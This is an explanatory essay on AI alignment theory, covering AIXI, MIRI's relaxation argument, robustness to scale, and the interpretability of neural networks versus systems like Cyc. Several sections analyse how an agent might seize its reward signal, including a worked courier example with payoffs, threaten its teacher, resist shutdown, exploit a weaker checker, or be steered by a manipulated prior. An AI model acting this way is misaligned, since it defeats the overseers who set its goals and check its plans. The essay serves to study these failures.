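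Shannon then described programs that could run in practice, which looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions they reached with a rough formula. Programmers needed another 47 years, and several new ideas about which lines of play to skip, before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The perfect program was therefore no guide to how soon a practical one would come, but it did show what the work consisted of. Poe had no notion of searching a tree of moves, and without that idea he could not have begun on a practical program.

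Chess is also an unusually convenient problem. The program has all the rules, the position stays the same while it computes, and nothing on the board can damage the computer. No amount of computing power would make these assumptions true of other problems. A courier firm's agent on an infinitely fast computer still couldn't account for a bridge closure until it received some sign of it, and one of the firm's own vans could crash into the building that houses the computer. A conclusion about an ideal agent may depend on any of these assumptions, so it's important to identify which.

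### AIXI in one line

AIXI drops the assumption that the agent knows the rules of its environment. It keeps the unlimited computing power, and it keeps the wall between the agent and the world. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

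| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k and m | The present step and the last step of the agent's life |
| a, o and r | An action, the observation that follows it, and the reward that comes with the observation |
| q | A program that might describe the environment |
| U | A universal computer, which can run any program; U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of observations and rewards that q gives in response to the actions |
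| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| Σ and max | Add over all possibilities, or take the best one; the round brackets contain what varies |
| argmax | The action that gives the best total |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes every program that fits both the agent's whole history and one possible future, and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ(q). A program that makes one wrong prediction is excluded. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler descriptions of the world count for more. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting, called the universal or Solomonoff prior, and predicting with it is called Solomonoff induction. The square bracket adds up the rewards. The alternating max and Σ do what the chess program does with moves and replies, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do next instead of assuming the worst.

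Suppose AIXI has one decision left and only two programs still fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for the usual delivery route and 0 for a new one. The longer predicts 0 for the usual route and 3 for the new one. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the usual route and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the new one, so AIXI takes the usual route. If an earlier delivery had contradicted the shorter program, only the longer one would remain and AIXI would take the new route.

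*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, although another agent may do better in a particular one. No finite computer, however large, could compute the AIXI formula exactly, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no general procedure can identify them all. AIXI needs a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that answers questions no ordinary computer can settle.

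An agent with infinite computing power still has an inductive bias, and someone has to choose it. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so on the choice of U. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, a 2009 survey of the theory, describes Solomonoff's prior as a basis for prediction that outperforms all other predictors in a strong sense. But acting is harder than predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a result of Leike and Hutter about a "dogmatic prior". An agent with this prior starts with a strong belief that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it never departs and never sees the evidence that would correct the belief.

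### The failure that the formula makes exact

Rewards appear in the formula only as numbers that arrive with the observations, and nothing in it refers to what people meant by them. Suppose a courier agent earns 0.6 per step for honest deliveries, but could instead spend ten steps without reward taking control of the reward signal and then collect 1 per step. With 100 steps left, tampering earns 90 and honest work earns 60, but with only 20 steps left, tampering earns 10 and honest work earns 12. AIXI chooses the option with the larger total, provided the programs that still fit its history predict the totals correctly.

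Before AIXI, a designer could always answer criticism of a proposal by saying he had meant something slightly different. AIXI is a complete formula, so its meaning is fixed, though people may still disagree about what follows from it. In 2012 Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run. He also wrote that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward. He called such questions largely unexplored, but thought the formula made definite answers possible. Ten years later he, Cohen and Osborne argued that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in their own reward.

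This result holds even though AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, because the reward signal comes from the environment. The separation makes questions about AIXI's own survival harder. AIXI considers only computable programs and is not itself computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues observe, it cannot think of itself as part of its environment. It can't properly represent the possibility that someone drops an anvil on its computer. An argument that AIXI would resist shutdown therefore needs more care than one about its reward signal.

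### The relaxation argument

MIRI used unbounded analysis to choose its research problems. It asked what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier, for instance if they had enormous computing power and a simple goal. It made the strong claim that solutions to these problems would help make AI safer whatever its architecture.

The researcher John Wentworth gave the clearest version of this reasoning in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. He compares the reasoning to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver of a petrol car hardly thinks about filling stations, because they are everywhere, but charging stations might determine an electric car's whole route. Good planners start with the hard parts. Data and computing power are quickly getting cheaper, so Wentworth treats any problem that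 more of them would solve as an easy part. Accurate prediction is also easy on this view, because people know in principle how to predict as well as the data allow. The hard parts of making AI safe are the problems that more data and computing power would not solve.

This reasoning works by relaxing a problem, which means removing one of its constraints. Suppose a firm wants a safe courier agent that runs on a computer costing no more than £10,000. Any program that meets this demand would still meet it if the firm dropped the price limit. Dropping the limit can therefore add solutions but can't remove any, so the relaxed problem is never harder than the original. If nobody can build a safe courier agent even with no limit on price, nobody can build one that runs on a £10,000 computer.

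This argument covers all methods. A neural network, a symbolic planner and a program written by some method not yet invented are all programs, so a solution that used any of them would also solve the relaxed problem. A solution to the relaxed problem may not solve the real one, as the 47 years of work on chess show. The lack of a known solution doesn't show that none exists, and the relaxed problem may look hard only because few people have worked on it.

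Another commenter, Donald Hobson, defended the practice for a different reason. He expects good finite algorithms to approach a simple algorithm that needs unlimited computing power as their own resources grow, and the unlimited version is often easier to find. For example, brute-force search is easier to think of than the slope calculations in gradient descent. On this account, the ideal algorithm gives engineers a starting point, and its value depends on whether anyone manages to approximate it.

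John Maxwell raised the main difficulty in a comment on Wentworth's post. Some failures don't occur in any existing system but might occur in an algorithm with unlimited data and computing power. Maxwell asked whether such a failure would result from scaling up any algorithm or only the one under discussion. Nobody expects to run Solomonoff induction, so a flaw in it might not matter.

Wentworth agreed that a problem isn't hard just because one algorithm with unlimited computing power fails on it. Designers without limits on computing power can use Solomonoff induction, but they don't have to. If another method avoids the failure, the problem is easy with unlimited resources, just as it is with ordinary ones. A problem is a good candidate for a hard one only if nobody knows a way around it, whatever the resources.

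To use this as a test, we must look for another design that does the same job with unlimited computing power but without the failure. The design has to do the same job because one that does nothing avoids every failure.

### Interference with the reward signal

MIRI describes how to solve any task that comes with a score by brute force. For example, the task could be set by a box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A version of AIXI that considers only programs up to some length would become very good at answering questions about pictures, but only if the box were indestructible. It never examines how its hypotheses produce a score. If it can break the box open and fix the score at the maximum, its search will very probably select that plan.

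The obvious way to avoid this is to build a program whose goal is something in the world rather than a high score. MIRI's example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to factories and laboratories, whose task is to make as much diamond as possible. "Diamond" here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program has to model the world, predict the result of each plan, and choose the plan that would produce the most diamond.

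For the last step, the machine has to find the carbon in its own model. AIXI's hypotheses don't help, because they are arbitrary programs that output observations, and nothing marks which part of such a program represents an atom. Someone could instead write a model with labelled atoms, but if the machine then discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it would rebuild its model from those. It would have to apply the label "carbon" to the right arrangement of the new parts, or it would start making something else. MIRI knew of no way to write a program that does this, even for the computer the size of Jupiter.

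So on Wentworth's test, interference with reward is avoidable in itself, but the known way to avoid it leads to a problem that MIRI could not solve even with unlimited computing power. That problem is how to give a machine a goal about the world rather than about its inputs. The unambitious agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter doesn't solve it, because that agent does a more limited job and stays harmless by coming to believe that nothing outside affects its reward. Imitating people also avoids the problem, as long as nobody asks the imitator to pursue goals that people don't know how to achieve.

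This is good evidence that the problem does not come from deep learning, but not that every capable machine will have it. The diamond-maker in MIRI's example has to be reliable however much it learns and however hard it searches. A customer who wants a few industrial diamonds would accept a much lower standard, which may allow solutions that the example rules out.

### The manipulated prior

Maxwell's own example was the "malign universal prior", the claim that someone could manipulate the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every program, including programs that simulate whole universes. A short program is enough to simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve inside it. If these beings worked out that an agent somewhere was using the prior to make important decisions, they might make their universe output correct predictions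 for a long time, and then false ones that served their own purposes.

Whether this would work depends on the lengths of the programs, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the program that honestly describes the agent's surroundings is 500 bits long and the manipulated one is 480. The manipulated program would then have 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the honest one. The agent couldn't use its past observations to tell the two apart, since both programs fit them all.

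Alternative designs are easier to find here. Alongside Solomonoff induction, Wentworth mentions starting from a detailed physical model of the world and updating it on the evidence. Genewein and colleagues mention the "speed prior", which restricts AIXI's hypotheses so that the agent becomes computable. A prior that favours speed should heavily penalise a program that runs a universe for billions of years before making a prediction. Neither alternative comes with a proof that it is immune to manipulation. But a designer can still build a predictor without the feature that causes the trouble, which is considering any program however long it runs. On present evidence, the manipulated prior looks more like a quirk than a hard problem.

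One reason not to dismiss the scenario entirely is that language models may be distantly related to Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining a very large network on internet text can be seen as approximating universal compression with limited resources. But the scenario needs a hypothesis that runs a whole universe, and no trained network could do that. To worry about language models on these grounds, we would need a much smaller version of the scenario and an argument that training favours it.

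### Designing for more power than expected

A design can be safe because it is sound or because the AI is too weak to exploit the design's faults. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) suggests asking whether a proposal would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system's abilities changed. He considers increases and decreases in ability, and changes in the ability of one part of the system relative to another.

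For an increase, he suggests imagining that the system achieves the maximum of whatever it is optimising. Suppose that a courier agent's reward depends on customer ratings, and that its designers block every trick they can think of. The best remaining strategy is to deliver on time, which is what they wanted. A more capable agent finds a trick they didn't think of and no longer needs to make deliveries to get its reward.

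A decrease in ability can be dangerous when a design depends on accuracy. Garrabrant's example is a system that decides what to do by predicting what people would approve of. If its predictions are perfect, it does only what people would approve of. But if it builds each prediction on earlier ones, small errors multiply. With 100 predictions in a chain, each independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right is 37%. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, says that its author saw the value of this requirement only long after the value of the others was obvious.

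A change in relative ability matters when one part of a system checks another. If a planner improves faster than the program that looks for faults in its plans, the planner may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. One commenter thought that gradient descent gives some protection, because one update is unlikely to make a model much better, so the old model can check the new one. Another replied that planning and checking are different tasks, and training might improve a model faster at one than at the other. If the first commenter is right, deep learning has an advantage here over a method that improves in sudden jumps.

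Garrabrant thought the whole standard would be very difficult to meet, and he did not claim that every design must meet it. He thought people might have to rely on systems that fall short and be careful not to push them too far. In that case, he wrote, people should at least know what they are doing.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He argues that designers should consider what their AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it liked. If they predict that it would do harm, they should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power. He compares this to NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. Engineers would fix the fault even if the planets wouldn't line up for a century, because a program that fails in that case is probably mishandling a more general one.

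The test favours a system that stops by itself whenever it gains an unapproved ability over one with a pause button, which works only if people notice a jump in ability before it is too late. It also favours a narrow list of permitted actions over a list of forbidden ones, which is safe only if the designers have thought of everything harmful. New possibilities stay off the permitted list until someone adds them. Yudkowsky would still use physical barriers, such as shielding that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence in case the design fails.

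The relaxation argument doesn't justify the omnipotence test. Relaxing a problem gives the designers more resources and lets them ignore what they don't need. The omnipotence test gives the AI more power whether the designers want that or not, which can make the problem harder. For example, a weak program in a sealed room may be safe. It remains a solution when computing power is unlimited, because nobody has to make it stronger, but it fails the omnipotence test.

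The best defence of the test is that nobody knows how strong the AI will be. Genewein and colleagues list many limits that would apply to a superintelligence, including the speed of light, the time that real experiments take, and problems that no computer can solve quickly. They also admit that it is hard to work out from these limits whether it could achieve any particular thing. Another post from Conjecture uses "unbounded" for a force that is finite but has no known limit. An engineer can't calculate the buttresses a cathedral needs without knowing the load. The same uncertainty about AI is an argument for safety margins, even if no AI could be omnipotent.

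In the discussion at Arbital, an objector addressed as Paul questioned how far to take this. He imagined a system of many parts in which one becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thought safety in that case would be nice to have, but he didn't expect such large gaps to appear without the AI systems noticing. He added that designers could often say fairly precisely how large a gap was tolerable. Another participant replied that a good design should detect a widening gap and shut down. A third pointed out that this missed Paul's point, since he had called the gap unlikely, not harmless. How likely such gaps are is a question of evidence, and the answer may differ between methods. A test that doesn't mention neural networks can still be easier to satisfy with one method than another.

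### What a hypercomputer hides

Critics of unbounded analysis say that it removes what makes intelligence difficult, because intelligence can be specified in one line if resources are infinite. In practice, nearly all the work goes into achieving intelligence with finite resources, and the methods that succeed may look nothing like the ideal.

AIXI's record gives them some support. Hutter reported in 2012 that an approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. He expected it to go much further, but deep learning did so instead. Genewein and colleagues concede that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power to improve steadily. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining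 how to build a good one.

Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove a difficulty that safety researchers wanted to study. Suppose they ask how an agent could trust a more capable successor. If they assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly and watch what happens, the question disappears, but only because the agent is now bigger than its successor. Supporters of the method know this danger and treat a solution that comes too easily as a sign that they have left something out. AIXI hides a similar difficulty. Its definition fits on one line because the complexity of the world is in the infinitely many programs that the definition sums over. A program that runs on a real computer must hold that complexity somewhere, and Shane Legg has proved that a computable program can't predict complex sequences without being complex itself.

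Recent work relaxes some of the other idealisations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like themselves, which AIXI rules out by separating the agent from its environment. This corrects one assumption, but the theory remains as far from working systems as before.

A more specific criticism is that this reasoning assumes an AI's goal is separate from its world-model. In AIXI's formula, the goal is in the square bracket and the world-model is in the final sum, so a designer could replace the bracket and leave the rest alone. The diamond-maker likewise has a world-model and a separate procedure that ranks futures. According to Conjecture, MIRI's early work assumed that people would write the first version of a self-improving AI by hand and understand it. On that assumption, it made sense to look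 for the right goal and a proof that the machine would keep it, because the design would have a place to put the goal.

Language models have no such place, because whatever knowledge, preferences and habits of reasoning a model has are spread through the same weights. Larger models haven't separated into a body of facts and a short, readable rule for making decisions. Some researchers hope to find a separable goal in a trained network and replace it, but they would still have to identify human concepts in the network's internal representations, as MIRI's diamond-maker had to identify carbon.

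The criticism counts strongly against solutions that need a separate place for goals, but less against the list of unsolved problems. Even if designers had unlimited computing power and could build a machine with a separate place for its goal, MIRI couldn't tell them what to put there, and it isn't obvious that the problem gets easier without such a place.

Deep learning might help in one way, though. A language model can recognise a description of a diamond, although nobody told it how to represent carbon, because it learned the concept from human text. If such concepts turned out to be reliable enough to guide a powerful agent, deep learning would have solved a problem that MIRI couldn't solve even assuming a computer the size of Jupiter. This is consistent with the relaxation argument, because a working network would also solve the relaxed problem, in a way that researchers had missed.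 But nobody has established whether the learned concept of diamond would stay accurate if an agent searched hard for things that the network would count as diamonds.

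## Whether opacity comes from neural networks or from what they learn

A machine with a hostile plan would be less dangerous if people could look inside it and find the plan. Nobody can do this reliably with a large language model, and some critics of deep learning blame the "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a table of numbers) in which the model stores what it has learned. If they are right, people might be able to check the aims of an AI built some other way before relying on it. But if any machine that knew as much would be equally hard to read, changing the method would not make its aims easier to check.

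*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) agrees with the critics that nobody can make sense of the raw numbers that training adjusts. A single block of them might measure 4,096 by 512 by 1,024, which is about 2.1 billion numbers. But the post argues that alternatives that are easier to understand probably don't exist, and that talking about them distracts people with "fake options".

### A fact about tyres

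In a comment under *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes reduced the dispute to one question. A highly capable AI would know that tyres are usually black, and Byrnes asked whether a programmer had written that fact into its source code.

If programmers wrote in the fact that tyres are black, they must also have written in every other fact of that kind. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic, and that the code would be horribly complicated anyway because the world is complicated. Some tyres are white, for instance, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If no programmer wrote the fact down, the source code must define an algorithm that learned it. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which critics count among the inscrutable systems.

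The dilemma leaves room for a middle option, in which a learning program stores what it learns in a format that people chose in advance, such as one record for each concept. There might be a billion records, but nobody would have to read them all as long as an inspector could look up a particular one, such as the record about tyres. People who complain about matrices could accept this instead of demanding a program that a person could read from end to end.

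### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the most determined attempt to write the facts by hand in 1984. People were to write millions of common-sense facts and rules for his system, Cyc. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes, Lenat predicted that Cyc would then begin to learn for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. In *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), he reported that 100 person-years of work had gone into a scheme of roughly 100,000 general concepts. Liu's *Cyc* gives final figures of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came, and Liu finds no evidence that the system has general intelligence.

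Cyc stayed readable. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus explain that a user can follow every step behind an answer and check the source of each piece of knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example from a search for insider dealing. Cyc found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It applied the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, and flagged possible insider dealing.

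Size alone therefore does not make a system opaque. Reading all of Cyc's rules, at one every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 42 years. Although no one could keep them all in mind, anyone could check the few rules behind a particular answer.

One failed project can't show that hand-written knowledge will never be enough. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that researchers outside Lenat's company may have ignored Cyc because it was a closed system, and Liu also thinks secrecy made things worse. Still, Cyc was a serious trial, with twice the labour and 120 times the rules of Lenat's minimum estimate. Its outcome supports Byrnes's view that people can't write down everything a capable machine would need to know, but not his further claim that the result would be inscrutable.

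Lenat and Marcus conclude that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine a language model with formal reasoning like Cyc's. People could then audit whatever the system worked out by logic, but they would understand the language model no better than before.

### Kinds of transparency

People who call Cyc readable and people who call it too big to understand can both be right because they mean different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several meanings of interpretability. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through all its calculations in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* means understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it will settle on a single solution.

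| System | Could a person work through all of it? | Does each part have a plain meaning? | Do people understand how training reaches its result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier model with two weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyc | No | Yes | People wrote the rules instead |
| Large language model | No | Mostly unknown | Only in part |

People can also explain a model after the fact without knowing its mechanism, which Lipton calls post-hoc interpretation. He points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense. We give reasons for our decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decisions.

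Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. A very long list of rules or a decision tree with many levels can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a simple model's weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age or a weak immune system. If frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, a model that leaves out frailty could make the vaccine look harmful.

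To catch a hostile plan, people would need to find the relevant parts of the system and know what those parts mean, but they wouldn't need to simulate all of it.

### What labels are worth

The parts of Cyc have plain meanings because people named them and wrote the rules that use them. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) questions how much the names contribute. Wentworth's example is a small diagram of causes and effects, of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses in his work. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. A program can use this diagram to calculate, for example, how likely it is to have rained if the pavement is wet.

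The program doesn't use the words that make the diagram look readable. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave the result of every calculation unchanged. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, which a label doesn't do.

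Suppose a garage trains a program to sort photographs, and one of its variables is labelled "tyre". After training, that variable may respond to any dark ring, including rubber seals and the rims of buckets. An engineer who trusts the label will believe the program can recognise tyres. To find out what the variable responds to, she would have to show the program many objects and watch the variable, as she would with an unlabelled neuron in a neural network. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, since nobody can look at an unlabelled number and imagine they know what it means.

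This argument is weaker against Cyc, because many hand-written rules determine how Cyc uses the concept of a tyre, so the concept's meaning does not depend on its name alone. If a program had learned a large diagram from data, people would have supplied neither the names nor the connections.

One commenter thought the opacity comes from learning rather than from neural networks. If an engineer chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match, the neural network would be readable. Pearl's diagrams are readable because nobody trained them. This seems mostly right, although the courier model shows that training alone doesn't make a system opaque. A system becomes opaque when training produces a great many parts and nobody has decided what each is for.

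Others objected that Wentworth's title claims too much. One commenter imagined a task that takes N unlabelled numbers with deep learning and M with a probabilistic model like Pearl's. If N is 5,000 and M is 5, the probabilistic model is easier to understand. If N is a quadrillion and M is a trillion, neither is readable, even though the probabilistic model is still a thousand times smaller. The commenter expected highly capable AI to resemble the second case, and proposed the milder title that models like Pearl's "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

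Another objection was that with a large diagram of causes, people know the procedure the program uses to get from evidence to conclusions, even if they can't name a single variable. Researchers would count it as a major advance to discover that a neural network was following such a procedure inside. With the diagram, they know the procedure from the start and have fewer places to search for dangerous computation. In this respect, neural networks do look worse than the alternatives.

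A specialist in probabilistic programming argued that useful models can be readable. His examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and an epidemic simulator, all large models of part of the world that people wrote and can read. He hoped that programs would learn to write such models. The reply was that they have done so only in small domains, such as recognising handwritten characters, where researchers designed the available building blocks to make sense to people. A model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated. It would have to include, for instance, the hunches a great physicist relies on when thinking about mathematics, and nobody knows how to label those in English.

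### The subject matter

1a3orn also thinks that a model built by another method would be just as hard to interpret, because of what it has to learn. Researchers have worked out completely how some small networks do simple tasks, and have found that networks trained on images build detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. But language can describe anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so a network trained on all human text has far more to represent. 1a3orn predicts that any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its design. Nobody has built such a model without a neural network, so the prediction is untested.

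1a3orn adds that matrices may even be the easiest option to understand. The only other thing known to produce general intelligence is a brain, whose cells fire at different times and can't be copied or read out exactly. A neural network does its arithmetic in synchronized steps, and anyone with the weights can copy it, stop it, change one number and run it again. This makes networks easier to study than brains, but it is little evidence about designs that nobody has invented yet. 1a3orn suspects that general intelligence always requires huge numbers of simple connected units, because evolution and engineers have both succeeded only that way, though he admits that this doesn't prove it.

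He compares people who call the matrices inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions and concludes that astronomy needs a different approach. Kepler found his laws in those tables. The comparison shows that a mass of numbers may hide a simple pattern, but facts about tyres may not be as simple as the orbits of the planets.

### Legg's theorem

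Some people argue that a capable learner has to be complicated, citing a theorem that Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

The theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program could generate. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always returns a guess about the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

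For any predictor, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it always guesses wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the digits before it. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and after that always repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Digits so far | Predictor's guess | Digit written down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
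| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result alternates between 1 and 0, yet this predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same procedure would produce a different sequence that that predictor would get wrong.

A program that writes the contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few fixed instructions to run it, flip its answer and repeat. If those instructions take *c* bits, the sequence is at most *c* bits more complex than the predictor. Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. Putting the two facts together gives

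n < complexity of the contrary sequence ≤ complexity of the predictor + c

and so the predictor's complexity is greater than n − c. If *n* is a million bits and *c* is 100, the predictor needs more than 999,900 bits. Legg also proves that suitable predictors exist whose complexity is only slightly above *n*, so the limit is nearly exact. Solomonoff induction escapes it only because no computer can run it.

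A second theorem shows that beyond some value of *n*, which Legg puts at around 1,000, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. That would be a contradiction, because the program would be a short description of the predictor, and a predictor that learns all those sequences has no short description.

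Neither theorem addresses whether people can read the predictor. A program that must be a million bits long could consist of sentences or of unlabelled numbers. An encyclopedia is complex in Legg's sense, because no short program could print it, but a child can look up tyres in it. Cyc is also both complex and readable.

The theorems also apply only to a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A very simple program that always guesses 0 will eventually learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. Legg shows that the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. One fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach. For the hundredth digit, that limit is more than 10^30 steps, so the theorems give little reason to think that predicting ordinary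 things requires a long program.

That short predictor is useless in practice because it runs an astronomical number of programs to make each guess. Real machines probably have to be large because remembering a fact, such as that tyres are black, takes much less time than working it out again.

### What happens to an elegant program when it learns

Cole Wyeth considers the hope of making AI safe by writing a beautiful program for intelligence. He thinks a fairly short program of this kind is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise". His main example is large neural networks. He reads Legg's theorem in a similar way, because the enormous trained model picks up new patterns from users' text, not the short program that trained it. He calls his argument intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

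Wyeth's most interesting reason comes from data compression. Suppose a program records the colours of 1,000 tyres, 990 black and ten white. Instead of storing 1,000 colours, it could store only the positions of the ten white tyres, which takes about 100 binary digits. Those digits alone would look random, because the program could use any pattern left in them to shorten the record further. If learning is a kind of compression, as Wyeth suggests, a mind that had learned a great deal would also look random from outside.

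But an engineer who knew the format could read off the ten white tyres in seconds. A compressed file also looks like noise, but people can open it because someone wrote down how to decode it. Training gives a neural network both the compressed knowledge and the means of using it, and nobody has written down how to decode that knowledge. So Wyeth's argument explains why learned knowledge would look opaque at first, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn to decode it, or that a different learning program couldn't use a format they already knew.

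He also cites Blum's speedup theorem, under which some problems have no fastest program because a faster one always exists. One commenter explained that the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers. The theorem concerns artificial problems, but it illustrates how a program can get faster by becoming longer and less elegant.

Wyeth thinks a system's safety depends mainly on what it optimises. A complicated program that optimises the same thing as an elegant one may be about as safe, and he suspects that even the simplest learner could develop internal aims that its designers didn't choose. He does expect a deeper understanding of intelligence to help people pick a better target. A less hopeful commenter wrote that a good understanding of a system often "just means you know how the AI will kill you".

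### Models built to be read

The best evidence that learned systems can be readable comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, she describes working with New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. About 1% of Manhattan's manholes did so each year. Her team turned messy records, some from the 1890s, into tiny models that the company could understand. When the engineers saw that one model relied on the number of neutral cables, they said this made no sense. They were right, and the cause was a flaw in the database.

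Readers of a model can catch more serious mistakes in the same way. Lipton recalls a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

Rudin's team then turned to mammograms, for which the usual models are opaque neural networks. The team also used neural networks, but forced them to reason by comparison with past cases and show which part of an earlier image resembles part of the new one. A doctor can look at the two parts and disagree. Rudin says this constraint did not reduce accuracy on standard computer vision tests, and her students adapted the design to brain scans of critically ill patients within a couple of months. The design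 makes the main step of the reasoning visible but does not explain all of the arithmetic the network uses to calculate the resemblance.

She is much more critical of methods that explain an opaque model afterwards. She argues that if the explanations were always right, people could use them instead of the model, so some of them must be wrong. A prisoner denied bail based on such a model's prediction might never learn the true reason.

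Her results show that a neural network trained on a difficult task need not be opaque. They are also evidence that opacity doesn't come from the subject matter alone, since two networks can learn from the same kind of image and only one of them have reasoning that people can follow. But the questions about mammograms and manholes were narrow, and the team knew what to build in because experts already knew what good reasoning about them looks like. Rudin says that readable models are harder to train for this reason, and that systems like ChatGPT remain very difficult to understand. Nobody can specify in advance how to reason well about every topic people write about.

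This evidence suggests that language models are opaque mainly because they learn an enormous amount in a format that nobody chose. Neural networks contribute to the opacity because they make it easy to learn this way and give people less help in understanding the result than a causal diagram would. How much they contribute depends on whether a system could learn as much in a format that people chose, and no one has built such a system.

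### What researchers can read in language models

Even if nobody chose the format, researchers can try to discover it. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published one of the most detailed attempts, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studies several versions of its language model Claude.

The researchers wanted to know which patterns in the numbers that pass between the layers make the model more inclined to say a given word, either at once or later on. The effect of a pattern varies with the context, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

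J = average of (change in the final layer's numbers ÷ change in this layer's numbers)

For example, if strengthening a pattern by one unit raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, its average effect is 2. J is a large table of these average effects. The researchers use it to translate the numbers at a middle layer into a ranked list of words, a technique they call the Jacobian lens. The words need not appear in anything the model reads or writes.

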